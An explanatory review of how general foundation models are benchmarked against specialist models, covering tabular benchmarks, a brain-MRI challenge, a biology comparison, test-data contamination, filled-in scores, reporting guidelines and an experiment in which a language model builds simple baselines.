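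The difference in error is smaller than one would expect from the Elo gap. On average, the best entry on each dataset had an error 15.1% below RealMLP's and 7.6% below TabPFN-3.5's, so replacing RealMLP with TabPFN-3.5 would reduce the error by very roughly 8%.

The lead holds for both classification and regression. In *TabFM*, Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026) describe Google's model of the same name, which has about 400 million weights. In their slightly earlier comparison, TabFM scored 1769 on the 38 classification datasets and 2055 on the 13 regression datasets. Tuned RealMLP, without ensembling, scored 1437 and 1623.

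The order among the general models is much less certain. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), published by Neuralk-AI, which sells access to its own tabular model, gives the official standings of 16 November. A newer version of LimiX-2 led with 1998 points, and Kumo-Tabular had 1971. Neuralk-AI's Seldon came fourth with 1904, but its interval overlaps those of the three entries above it.

### Groups, dates and a million rows

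TabArena uses only random splits, and just two of its datasets have more than 100,000 rows. Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, created BeyondArena to find out whether general models also lead on harder data. ("IID" stands for "independent and identically distributed", the usual label for data that suit a random split.) They examined 1,128 datasets by hand and kept 142, with between 100 and a million training rows. Each dataset has the kind of split that matches its use:

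- A random split suits 103 of the datasets, where the new cases come from the same pool as the old ones.
- A temporal split trains on earlier rows and tests on later ones.
- A grouped split keeps all rows from one hospital, customer or country on the same side, so the model has to predict for a group it has never seen.

The right split depends on the purpose as well as the data. In an example from Purucker and colleagues, an investigator looking for fraud among past transactions can use a random split, while a bank that wants to stop fraud as it happens needs a temporal one. The wrong split can change how models rank. When the team used random splits on two grouped datasets, the model rankings had rank correlations of only 0.49 and 0.60 with those from the proper splits.

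The benchmark compared three general models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) with eight specialists: five tree-based methods, two neural networks and a linear model. The general models ran without tuning or fine-tuning. Each specialist was tuned with 25 random settings and then ensembled. By the formula for random search, 25 settings have a 72% chance of including one from the best 5% of the search space, so some specialists were probably under-tuned. That could explain some of their losses to the general models, and it makes the wins they did get more convincing.

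General models did best on tables with random splits and on tables with up to 10,000 training rows. Across the whole benchmark, they were significantly better than every specialist on half of the datasets, and at least one general model matched the best specialist on another 20%. Specialists were clearly better on the remaining 42 datasets, which were large, had grouped or temporal splits, had many columns, or had a column with very many categories.

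Those properties often occur together. For example, 57% of the temporal datasets have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others, so a general model may lose on temporal data only because the tables are large. To separate the causes, Purucker and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts the rank of the best general model from all the properties at once. Only a grouped split and having more than 100,000 training rows were significant. The other properties could still hurt a general model's rank, because 142 datasets may be too few to detect a moderate effect.

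Grinsztajn and colleagues report that TabPFN-3 beats gradient-boosted trees on tables of up to a million rows and 200 columns, even when the trees are tuned for eight hours. But when Purucker and colleagues ran TabPFN-3 on their 22 datasets with more than 100,000 training rows, it fell far behind the leaders. Both findings could be correct, because the second comparison also includes tuned neural networks, wider tables and many temporal splits.

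The grouped result depends partly on how Purucker and colleagues prepared the data. On datasets where every row has its own label, they removed the column that names the group so that models couldn't memorise it. This helped the average model, but TabPFN-2.6 did much better with the column left in, and the researchers say their results understate its performance.

In its own tests of TabPFN-3.5 on these datasets, Prior Labs gave the group column to the TabPFN models. Tuned and ensembled neural networks still did better on grouped, temporal and large data, but TabPFN-3.5 matched the best specialists on grouped and temporal splits of tables with up to 100,000 rows. A fairer test would use validation data to decide, for each model, whether to include the group column. Purucker and colleagues similarly recommend making such choices part of the search space.

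The general models' lead over RealMLP is much smaller on BeyondArena than on TabArena. TabPFN-3's lead falls from 150 points to 7, and TabPFN-3.5's falls from 384 to 152, even though the specialists had only an eighth as many settings to choose from. On the 44 BeyondArena regression datasets, TabPFN-3.5 is 109 points ahead of RealMLP. But the best entry's error is on average 5.9% below TabPFN-3.5's and 6.2% below RealMLP's, so the two are nearly equal on this measure. TabPFN-3.5 wins more often, but probably by small margins.

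Several of BeyondArena's ten authors have a stake in the result. Four are affiliated with Prior Labs, including two who helped develop TabPFN-2.6 and TabPFN-3, and another co-created both RealMLP and TabICLv2. The finding that general models lose on large and grouped data is easier to believe because it runs against Prior Labs' commercial interest. Prior Labs later tested TabPFN-3.5 and found the same weaknesses, though they were smaller.

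### Brain scans with two dozen labels

*Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) describes the FOMO25 challenge, which tested pre-trained models on brain scans with very few labels. The organisers, Munk, Cerri and colleagues, released 60,529 unlabelled scans from 11,187 people. Teams could pre-train only on these scans in one track and on any data in the other.

Each team then fine-tuned its model separately for three tasks: detecting an infarct (tissue killed by a blocked blood supply), outlining a meningioma (a tumour of the brain's lining) and estimating the person's age. The labelled scans for the first two tasks came from India and those for the third from Boston. All the test scans came from Danish hospitals, so the tests also involved new scanners and patients.

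Munk and colleagues trained two sets of specialists without pre-training, one on the labelled scans that the teams used and the other on the Danish validation scans, which came from the same hospitals as the test scans. The table compares both sets with the best pre-trained entry on each task from the track with fixed pre-training data.

| Task and measure | Specialist, same labels as the teams | Specialist, Danish labels | Best pre-trained entry |
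|---|---|---|---|
| Infarct, AUROC | 0.58 (21 cases) | 0.68 (80 cases) | 0.79 |
| Meningioma, overlap with the true outline (1 is perfect) | 0.09 (23 cases) | 0.24 (25 cases) | 0.26 |
| Age, average error in years | 16.8 (200 cases) | 13.1 (200 cases) | 11.0 |

Over all three tasks, 16 of the 19 pre-trained models ranked above the specialists trained on the same labels. Two ranked above the specialists trained on Danish labels, and for one of them, FOMO2JOMO, the difference was statistically significant. In the track with unrestricted data, no model significantly outperformed the Danish-trained specialists overall.

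This is good evidence that pre-training helps when a hospital has few labels and they come from elsewhere, but weaker evidence that general models beat good specialists. Munk and colleagues describe the Danish training set as notably larger than the one the teams used, but that is true only for the infarct task. Training a tumour-outlining network on 25 cases shows little about what it could do with hundreds, and Munk and colleagues say the results do not indicate what happens when labels are plentiful.

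The last column of the table also overstates how well the general models did, because it reports the best test score among ten entries for each task. Those scores came from three different teams. The team with the best infarct score had an overlap of only 0.003 on the meningioma task, so it missed the tumours almost completely. Even FOMO2JOMO, the overall winner, had an overlap of 0.095 on that task, well below the Danish-trained specialist.

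Two features of the design make it hard to credit the whole gain to pre-training. The specialists were not randomly initialised copies of the teams' networks, so differences in architecture and training method may have contributed. The teams could also test unlimited versions on the Danish validation scans, and they submitted 322 programs in total. Although they never saw the labels, they may have used the results to pick versions that suited Danish scans.

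FOMO2JOMO's entry in the unrestricted track gave the best age estimates, with an average error of 6.8 years. Munk and colleagues cite it as an example of how well supervised training works with large labelled datasets. Extra labels therefore seem to have helped age estimation more than pre-training on unlabelled scans did.

### A large win over a weak rival

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) introduces a general model with a trillion weights that reads text, images and scientific data, and argues that a large general model can beat specialised ones even at niche tasks. Its case study compares Intern-S1-Pro with Biology-Instruction, a language model specialised in biology, on 21 tasks with DNA, RNA and proteins. The general model's win of 75 points out of 100 looks more impressive than anything in the brain-scan results, but it may be due more to Biology-Instruction's weakness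 than to Intern-S1-Pro's strength.

| Task | Biology-Instruction | Intern-S1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Protein fluorescence | 2.57 | 78.14 |
| Enzyme function | 19.79 | 72.70 |
| Protein stability | 60.25 | 60.82 |
| Enhancer activity | 53.28 | 55.16 |
| RNA–protein interaction | 74.26 | 58.51 |
| Family of non-coding RNA | 63.09 | 34.50 |
| Average of all 21 tasks | 39.24 | 52.45 |

In the fluorescence task, a model predicts how brightly a protein glows. Biology-Instruction scored 2.57. If the score is a correlation times 100, as is usual for this task, its predictions were almost uncorrelated with the measurements. Both models learned from the same underlying dataset, although the Intern-S1-Pro team improved the form of the data for its own model. Intern-S1-Pro's success shows that the dataset contains a usable signal, so Biology-Instruction's near-zero score probably reflects a failure in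 training or in how it handles numbers.

Intern-S1-Pro wins 17 of the 21 tasks, and two of its four losses are by more than 15 points. Fluorescence and enzyme function account for nearly half of its lead in average score. The two models score almost the same on protein stability and enhancer activity, where the rival model works reasonably well.

The comparison supports the claim that Intern-S1-Pro is a better language model for biology than Biology-Instruction. The table doesn't include a network designed to predict fluorescence from a protein sequence, so it doesn't show whether either model is competitive with one. Such a network, trained on the same proteins, could score 60 or 85, and those scores would lead to different conclusions. Even a linear model on the sequence would be a more useful reference than Biology-Instruction, which learned almost nothing about this task.

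A results table can also lack strong baselines because its scores are old. Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3.5 on STRABLE, which has 108 tables containing text, and on MulTaBench, which has 40 tables with added text or images. It used the baseline scores published with each benchmark instead of re-running the baselines. This is safer than collecting scores from many unrelated papers, because each benchmark has one test procedure. But it leaves out every model released after the benchmark's paper, so TabPFN-3.5 came first only against the methods available at that time.

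### Could the model have seen the test data?

Contamination means that a model's pre-training data included test data or near copies of them. The model can then score well by reproducing memorised answers. This usually favours the general model, because a specialist trained only on the training part of the dataset has no test answers to memorise.

The risk that a general model wins because it saw test data in pre-training is greatest when that data included the labels. A DNA model pre-trained on the human genome may have seen many of the sequences in a human test set, but not the labels marking which ones are, for example, promoters. Seeing the sequences alone can still help a little. A biologist who applies the model to the same genome would also get this benefit, but it would disappear on a newly sequenced species.

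The most reliable way to rule out memorisation is to pre-train on data that cannot contain the test set. TabPFN-3, TabFM and Seldon learned only from artificial tables. To make a table, their developers draw a random network of causes and effects, generate numbers from it and choose one variable as the column to predict. TabArena's real customer and patient records are not in the training data, so these models' lead cannot come from memorised rows.

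Developers who train on real data can search it for copies of the test sets. Prior Labs fine-tuned one version of an earlier model on 43 real tables and, according to *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), removed any that duplicated datasets in TabArena or its own internal benchmarks. Such searches can miss near copies, because one dataset can circulate in several versions. Still, contamination is an unlikely explanation for the general models' lead, because the later TabPFN-3, trained only on artificial tables, has 1626 points at default settings in the October standings, compared with 1499 for the version fine-tuned on real tables.

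A model can also be contaminated through a tool it uses. Kong and colleagues also tested TabFM-Auto, in which the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash writes new columns for each dataset and repeatedly improves them using validation scores. This raised TabFM's rating from 1769 to 1941 on classification and from 2055 to 2392 on regression. TabFM itself was not trained on real tables, but Gemini was trained on human writing, which may include discussions of these public datasets and code for solving them. The gain may come from Gemini's general knowledge of, say, house prices, or from solutions it memorized. Repeating the test on private tables or hiding the dataset and column names would help separate these explanations.

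Forecasting models need a different check, because many of them are trained on real historical series. The cleanest test uses only measurements published after the model's release, which can't have been in its training data. The researcher should run the specialist on the same new period, since some years are harder to predict than others. Suppose a general model's error is 12% below a specialist's on data from before its release and only 4% below on later data. A harder year would tend to raise both errors, so the smaller gap would suggest that some of the older data was in the general model's training set. It could also mean that conditions had changed in ways that hurt the general model more, so one new period is not enough to decide between the two explanations.

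This kind of check would be useful for Toto, the general forecaster whose entire lead over Auto-AR came from one series. Contamination could explain that lead, but so could a difference in how the teams prepared the data.

FOMO25 used Danish test scans that were not public, and the organisers ran the teams' programs on a secure cluster without general internet access. The teams could still learn from the validation leaderboard, but they could not have pre-trained on the test scans unless an entry in the unrestricted track had access to the hospitals' own records.

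Developers can still tune a model trained on artificial tables to a public benchmark, by releasing whichever version scores best on it. Prior Labs says it adjusted the artificial tables for TabPFN-3.5 towards grouped data, wide tables and columns with many categories, which are among the areas where BeyondArena had exposed weaknesses. That is a sensible way to improve a model, but it means BeyondArena is no longer an entirely independent test of TabPFN-3.5.

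Testing general models on new datasets from another group helps show whether their wins depend on tuning to familiar data. TabBench-Bio, a benchmark of 46 biomedical datasets built by an independent team, allows at most 100 training rows per dataset in its main setting. According to Neuralk-AI's summary of the November standings, Kumo-Tabular led with 1240 points, Seldon had 1210 and TabPFN-3.5 had 1193, while a default random forest had 1000. The general models therefore also do well on data that few of their developers are likely to have used for tuning, although a default random forest is a weak baseline.

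### Datasets left out and results filled in

When a general model can't run on some datasets because of its size limits, researchers can exclude those datasets for all models or fill in a score for the general model. These choices shift the result in opposite directions.

Leaving out datasets that a model can't handle favours that model, since they are often the ones on which it would do worst. The TabPFN-2.5 report compares its model with each other general model only on the datasets that the other model can handle, and its most prominent chart covers only the TabArena classification datasets that suited the older TabPFNv2. TabPFN-2.5 beat default XGBoost every time on classification tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and 87% of the time on larger ones. Both figures are high partly because default XGBoost is easy to beat, but a reader who saw only the first would expect too much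 of TabPFN-2.5 on a large table.

A restricted comparison is fair if the claim has the same restriction. Someone with data on 2,000 patients doesn't care how a model performs on a million rows. But it is a mistake to present a win on only the datasets a model can handle as a win on the whole benchmark.

Filling in a missing score usually hurts the model that failed. BeyondArena follows TabArena's rule and gives that model the score of a default random forest, which has an Elo of only 873 on BeyondArena. By the Elo formula, tuned and ensembled RealMLP should beat the random forest on about 88% of datasets, so a filled-in score is very likely to lose to RealMLP's. If a specialist runs out of time or memory, this rule favours the general model.

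A reader can calculate how much the missing results could matter. Suppose a general model runs on 120 of 142 datasets and beats the best specialist on 84 of those 120.

| Treatment of the 22 missing datasets | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Left out | 84/120 = 70% |
| Counted as losses | 84/142 = 59% |
| Counted as wins | 106/142 = 75% |

The true figure must lie between 59% and 75%, so this model wins more often than not however we treat the missing data. If it had won only 65 of the 120 datasets, the range would be 46% to 61%, and whether it won more often than not would depend on the 22 datasets that nobody ran.

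Purucker and colleagues ran TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT only on the 120 datasets with up to 100,000 training rows and used a default random forest's scores for the other 22. The general models' poor results on large data could have been an artefact of the substituted scores. When the team repeated the analysis on the 120 datasets alone, the general models caught up with the specialists in several categories. They then compared the models on the 22 large datasets without substituted scores, using TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 as the general models because both could run on all of them. Both did badly, so the weakness on large tables is real, at least for those two models.

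Filled-in scores can also determine the ranking among general models. Neuralk-AI's own benchmark, TabBench, replaces a failed result with CatBoost's score. Seldon ranks first there on the nine datasets with at least 50,000 rows, but Kumo-Tabular and five other models failed on two of the nine. Seldon's ability to run on those two datasets is an advantage for users with similar tables. Testing whether it is also more accurate would require comparing the models on the seven datasets they all completed.

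## What must a paper report, and how can others check it?

Readers can recalculate a win rate without the filled-in results only if the authors say which results they filled in. Authors also need to report which scores they copied, how they split the data and how they tuned the models, so that readers can check these too. Authors tend to document their own model much better than the baselines, but readers need details of both to judge a comparison.

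### What authors leave out

Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa (2024), in *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction*, reviewed 56 papers that used deep learning to predict which parts of a program contain faults. The papers came from leading software-engineering conferences between 2019 and 2022. Mukhtar and colleagues ran none of the models and recorded only what was documented in each paper or its code repository.

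| What the authors provide | For their own model | For the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Any information about tuning | 73% | 22% |
| The ranges of settings searched | 25% | 6% |
| The best settings found | 7% | 0% |
| Code (36 papers with a working repository) | 97% | 25% |

Authors who don't mention tuning the baselines may still have tuned them. But tuning several deep networks on several datasets can take days or weeks, and Mukhtar and colleagues find it surprising that authors would do so much work and not mention it. They suspect that some authors tuned only their own model. In 78% of these papers, a reader cannot tell whether a baseline's score comes from a default run or a tuned one.

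Shared code often isn't enough to check how a model was tuned. Only five of the 36 repositories contained the tuning code. Many had fixed settings written into the model, which could be the last values the authors happened to try. About a third of the papers split their data into training and test sets with no validation set, so any tuning in those papers may have used the test data.

An older audit, *Benchmarking Crimes* (van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues, 2018), examined whether the comparisons themselves were sound in 50 papers from 2010 and 2015 that introduced defences against attacks on software. Such papers mainly compare running speed, because a defence slows the program it protects. The proper baseline is usually the undefended program at its default settings. Twelve of the 50 papers lacked a proper baseline, and another five didn't give enough detail to tell. Fair treatment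 of competing defences was relevant to only 15 papers. Four of these treated a competitor unfairly, for instance by running it in a poor configuration, and two more were unclear.

These numbers are small and come from a different field, so they are a poor guide to how often papers on general models compare them unfairly with specialist models. The audit is more useful as evidence about peer review. Two readers assessed each paper separately, using only its text, and disagreed on at least one point in eight of the 50 papers. Only one paper had none of the 22 faults on their list, and the average paper had five. A careful reader with a checklist can apparently find most of these problems, but the original reviewers had let them through.

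### What the guidelines ask for

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist of 32 items that 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on. Authors should identify the exact version of their data and code, provide a script that reproduces every result, explain which samples they excluded, and describe in detail every model they trained. One module covers data leakage, in which test information reaches a model during training.

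The checklist is for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, such as how predictable people's lives are. Most papers that introduce a general model aim instead to improve machine-learning methods. The checklist isn't designed for that kind of research, but Kapoor and colleagues say parts of it could be useful there too. One such part is the first item, which asks authors to state the population their claim is about. For a general model, this means stating which kinds of dataset the benchmark is supposed to represent. The organisers of the Nucleotide Transformer benchmark, for example, would have to justify its large share of yeast tasks.

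Eimer and colleagues give much more specific advice about tuning in their guidelines for COSEAL, a network of researchers who study programs that choose or tune other algorithms. They say a baseline should get the same attention as the new method, whether the tuning is manual or automatic. They also ask authors to document the whole tuning process, record which version of a benchmark they used, and save each model's predictions with the true labels. They warn that the hypothesis "our method is better" is too vague to test, and that authors should say where, how and why they expect the method to work.

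The third set of recommendations is the 2026 Perspective *Benchmarking biomedical foundation models*, by Saez-Rodriguez, Schäfer, Kalavros and Stolovitzky. Allueva y Álava (2026), in *Benchmarking*, interviewed Julio Saez-Rodriguez, who heads research at the European Bioinformatics Institute, about the same subject. He argues that developers have a conflict of interest if they build a method, define the test and judge the result. He says someone else should do the final evaluation, using a dataset withheld from the developers while they build the method.

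The main disagreement is about how far to trust a developer who documents everything. The REFORMS checklist and the COSEAL guidelines are mostly about making a paper's own experiments open to inspection, while Saez-Rodriguez wants other people to run the decisive experiment. For comparisons with specialists, I think each approach addresses a problem that the other misses. A withheld test set stops developers from using test data to choose settings, but the specialist may still be untuned. Full documentation would reveal that, but it can't show how many times the developers looked at the test scores before they wrote the paper.

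The guidelines also differ in how much they prescribe. Kapoor and colleagues deliberately take no side in current debates about method, whereas Eimer and colleagues recommend identical tuning budgets.

Papers on general models need to report some extra items. The review *Virtual cells* calls on developers to disclose their pre-training sources, so that others can check for overlap with the test data. *Transformer models in genomics*, another review, proposes a standard for reporting model size, training cost and the origin of the data. It finds that developers release code and weights inconsistently, and that papers use such different metrics that nobody can combine their state-of-the-art claims.

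### A record for every score

Most of these requests fit into one supplementary table with a row for each score in the main results. Each row would show whether the authors copied the score or ran the method themselves. It would also list the score's source and date, the dataset version, the split, the code that computed the metric, the number of settings tried, the search space, the hours of computing and the random seeds.

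The example below uses two scores from *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI system built baselines for tasks from published studies. In this task, a model predicts a person's finger force from electrodes in the muscle. The published model comes from a June 2026 article by Baracat and colleagues. The two rows appear as columns to save space.

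| | Published model | New baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Error (lower is better) | 1.95 | about 1.91 |
| Copied or re-run | copied | re-run |
| Source and date | original article, June 2026 | new experiment, October 2026 |
| Dataset version | not stated | fixed release with checksums |
| Split | from the original study | reconstructed from the original study, one fold |
| Metric code | not stated | public scoring function |
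| Settings tried | not stated | one script per attempt |
| Search space | not stated | chosen by the AI in each script |
| Computing time | not stated | up to half an hour per attempt, on four processor cores |
| Seeds | not stated | five independent attempts |

"Not stated" means that the paper that copied the score doesn't give the information. The original article may contain the missing details, and anyone who copies a score can easily look there. Without them, a reader can see that the baseline's error is about 2% lower, but not whether the two models were tuned similarly or whether 1.95 is an average over several folds. A reader could reasonably conclude from the table that the two models perform about equally on this task, but not that the baseline is better.

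The table also needs a column for unusual data preparation, which even a full record of learning rates and seeds would miss. The instructions for this task told the AI to build a separate model for each person and each direction of movement. In another experiment, the AI had the article's text and all the training data but not that instruction, and its error was about 5.0, compared with 5.59 for always predicting a constant. So one sentence of instructions accounts for most of the difference between a baseline that matches the published model and one that is nearly useless.

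Filling in the record takes little time if the authors keep logs as they work. It would take much longer for a paper with dozens of copied scores, such as the one on TxGemma, but a reader could then see from the blanks which scores come from a known split.

### What released predictions add

Authors who follow reporting standards describe what they did. If they also release each model's prediction for every test example, others can check the comparison without training any models. They can compute a different metric, look at one group of patients separately, or run a paired test.

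Suppose two models take the same test of 500 molecules. The general model gets 400 right and the specialist gets 410. These totals are compatible with very different evidence:

| Molecules that only the specialist gets right | Molecules that only the general model gets right | p-value of a sign test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 40 | about 0.34 |

In the first case, the models agree on 490 molecules and the specialist wins all ten disagreements, which would rarely happen by chance. In the second, they disagree on 90 molecules and split them fairly evenly. Both cases give scores of 0.80 and 0.82 in a results table, so readers need a file with each model's result on all 500 molecules to tell them apart.

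Predictions on the validation data are useful too. With both sets of predictions, a later team could add the old model to a post-hoc ensemble, or check whether the authors chose the version with the best validation score. The files don't cover versions that the authors tried and left out, so they can't replace the record of tuning.

Publishing test labels lets later developers use them to choose their settings. Organisers can prevent this by keeping the labels private and computing new metrics on request, but readers then have to trust the organisers.

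### Maintained benchmarks and predictions made in advance

A paper's results table is fixed at publication, but the organisers of a maintained benchmark can add new models and re-run old ones. In *All benchmarks*, Cannoodt describes one such benchmark, Open Problems, which includes general models for single-cell data. *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* applies the same idea to 13 general single-cell models and several classical baselines. The framework's developers packaged the models in containers, which bundle a program with the software it needs, and used the same data preparation, splits and metrics for all of them.

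Containers remove one of the main reasons for copying scores, but they preserve a baseline's settings along with its code. If the organisers packaged a task-specific model with poor default settings, every later general model will beat the same weak baseline, and the comparison will look more reliable because it is standardised. Someone has to remain responsible for improving the baselines. *Virtual cells* recommends that benchmarks supply simple baselines, split definitions, evaluation code that runs, and flags for failed runs. The flags would let readers see which results are missing before they see an average.

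The benchmark can also be flawed. *Critical assessment in the age of AI* treats evaluating the benchmark as part of the assessment, alongside evaluating the methods. In early experiments, Ellington and colleagues had to drop a task because the number of times a row was repeated in the test file revealed its label, so a model could have scored well without learning any biology.

Independent contests go further by testing entrants on data they have not seen. In CASP, held every two years, researchers predict the shapes of proteins whose structures laboratories have only just determined. Saez-Rodriguez credits the contest with helping drive the progress that led to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure. He co-founded BEACON, a new consortium that connects CASP with similar efforts in other areas of biomedicine.

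Gillenwater and Greene (2026), in *Generalization of biological foundation models requires prospective validation across contexts*, propose a prospective test for general models in biology. Developers would publish verifiable predictions before they learn the experimental results, and the experiments would span different laboratories, donors and tissues. The test results then could not leak into the training data, and developers could not use them to choose settings. Each round needs costly new laboratory work, so it will probably cover far fewer datasets than an ordinary benchmark and have wider margins of error. If nobody submits a well-tuned task-specific model, a general model can also win fairly without settling whether it is more accurate than such a model.

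### An AI system that builds the baseline

Reviewers rarely have time to build a missing baseline, so Ellington and colleagues tested whether a language model could do it for them. With the help of AI agents, they selected 36 prediction tasks from open-access articles published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each task came from a study that had introduced a deep-learning method and made its data public. The tasks cover eight fields and include predicting drug-protein binding, molecular energies and mutation effects. The team did not use any baseline results to choose them.

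The procedure for each task was:

1. The team reconstructed the task from the article, with its inputs, labels, split and metric.
2. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the training data, the test inputs without their labels, and a written description of the task. Claude had no internet access.
3. Claude wrote one script and ran it once. The script could use four processor cores for up to 30 minutes, with no graphics processor and no pre-trained weights.
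4. A separate program compared the predictions with the hidden test labels.
5. The team repeated steps 2 to 4 five times and took the median result.

They report the result as "simple baseline strength", a normalised score in which a trivial predictor gets 0 and the published deep-learning model gets 1. In the finger-force task, the published model's error is 3.64 lower than the trivial predictor's and the simple baseline's is about 3.68 lower, so the strength is 3.68/3.64, or 1.01.

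The baseline matched or beat the published model on 12 of the 36 tasks. Across all 36, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. The mean is lower because six tasks had strengths below 50%, including predicting where in a cell a protein is found and how strongly two strands of DNA bind. In all six, Claude received raw sequences, text descriptions of structures, or the positions of atoms instead of ready-made columns of features. But Claude did about as well as the published model on several other tasks with inputs of this kind, so raw inputs alone don't explain the low strengths.

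Some of these baselines may not have been simple. The instructions asked for a reasonable model, not a simple one, and 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a valid score used PyTorch, a library for neural networks, so some baselines may have been deep-learning models. Gradient-boosted trees appeared in 85 scripts. All the baselines were quick to train and used no pre-training, which makes them useful comparisons for a general model.

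### What recovering 95.5% of the gap means

A strength of 95.5% sounds close to a tie, but its meaning depends on how far the published model is from the trivial one. For three of the tasks, this is the error that a baseline would have if its strength were exactly 95.5%:

| Task | Trivial error | Published error | Error at 95.5% strength | Excess over the published error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility in organic solvents | 1.102 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.7% |
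| Finger forces | 5.59 | 1.95 | 2.11 | 8% |
| Energies of metal clusters | 913 | 41 | 80 | 96% |

On solubility, the two models would be practically equal. On metal clusters, the baseline would recover nearly all of the gap between guessing and the published model, but its errors would still be twice as large as the published model's, which might make it useless to a chemist. The median of 95.5% is therefore good evidence that simple methods usually achieve most of a deep-learning model's improvement over guessing, but much weaker evidence that they could replace the model.

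The count of 12 matches or wins doesn't have this problem, because a strength of 1 means equal scores whatever the trivial error is. But the count has no margin of error, and some of the wins and some of the 24 losses may be too narrow to mean anything.

A high strength also does not show that the original authors hid a strong baseline, because Ellington and colleagues compared their baselines with the proposed model, not with the best baseline already in the article. On two of the 36 tasks, the article already includes results for another method that beats the proposed model. A deep-learning model may also have other uses, such as helping biologists to interpret a sequence.

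### Failed attempts and visible answers

Of the 180 attempts, 23 stopped with an error and produced no valid score. Ordinary programming mistakes, such as an array of the wrong shape, caused 22 of these errors. The main results exclude all 23 attempts. Counting them as zeros lowers the mean from 85.7% to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring how well a simple method can do, because a reviewer could fix the bug or run the system again. The lower mean is better for a journal that wants a fully automatic check. Three of the tasks had only one or two valid attempts, so their medians are unreliable either way.

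The description Claude read before each attempt included the published model's score in at least 23 of the 36 tasks. Claude could have used the score as a target, though it doesn't reveal any test labels. The single-run design limits this advantage, because Claude couldn't keep revising a script until it reached that score. Ellington and colleagues also ran nine tasks without the description and masked the scores that appeared word for word in the article. Four of the nine were also among the 36, and their results matched the earlier ones on all but the finger-force task, where Claude lacked the instruction to build separate models. This suggests that visible scores mattered little, although four tasks is a small sample.

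Claude may also have seen the articles or datasets in its own training. To find out how much it relied on the information provided, the team removed that information in stages:

| What Claude received | Median strength |
|---|---|
| Full article and all the training data | 0.88 |
| Abstract and all the training data | 0.83 |
| All the training data, no article | 0.82 |
| Abstract and half of the training data | 0.80 |
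| Abstract and a tenth of the training data | 0.62 |
| Abstract and test inputs, no training data | 0.17 |
| Abstract only | 0.00 |

If Claude had remembered the test labels, it should have done well with the test inputs alone, but the median strength there was only 0.17. The baselines seem to have got most of their accuracy from the training data. Claude might still have benefited from remembering from other papers which kind of model suits a well-known dataset, an advantage that a human expert also has.

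### The published scores were copies

The team ran every baseline itself but copied the published scores instead of re-running the deep-learning models, so most of the risks of copying apply. Some tasks are only approximate reconstructions, because the original split was unclear or the data or code had changed since publication. Thirteen of the published scores are single numbers from studies that used several folds, while the baseline ran on only one fold, which would favour the baseline if that fold was easier than the others and the published model if it was harder. I expect some of these errors to cancel over 36 tasks, so the median is more trustworthy than the result for any one article.

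The published models probably benefited from more computing power and more tuning. Their developers could use graphics processors and work for months, whereas Claude had half an hour. For one task on how DNA controls genes in particular cell types, the published score is the best of 488 configurations.

More time may make the baselines stronger. On a set of nine tasks, a single attempt reached a mean strength of 0.88, whether the script could run for 30 or 150 minutes. Ten rounds of revision by Claude raised this to 0.92, and five hours of revision raised it to 0.96. With so few tasks, none of the gains was statistically significant. The longer runs also had another advantage, because only their descriptions had the published scores left in. In two of the five-hour runs, Claude used those scores to estimate how its own model would do on the test.

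An easier improvement is to run several attempts and keep the one with the best validation score. Among the valid attempts on the 36 tasks that reported a validation score, this choice gave a mean strength of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for the median attempt and 0.93 for the attempt that did best on the test data. A reviewer who follows this rule gets most of the benefit of five attempts without looking at the test labels.

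Most of the 36 published models are specialists, so the study isn't a direct test of general models. One exception is NucleicBERT, which its developers pre-trained on RNA sequences and then fine-tuned to predict how RNA folds. Claude's baselines, which had no pre-training, matched or nearly matched its score. The sample also includes only studies with public data in prominent journals, so the results could differ for other studies.

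When a quick baseline matches a general model, reviewers have good reason to ask the authors to run both on the same split and release the predictions. They learn less when the baseline does poorly, because half an hour on four processor cores is little compute, far less than DASHA used in genomics. On tasks such as protein location, where Claude recovered less than half of the gap, reviewers would still need a task-specific model from someone who knows the field.
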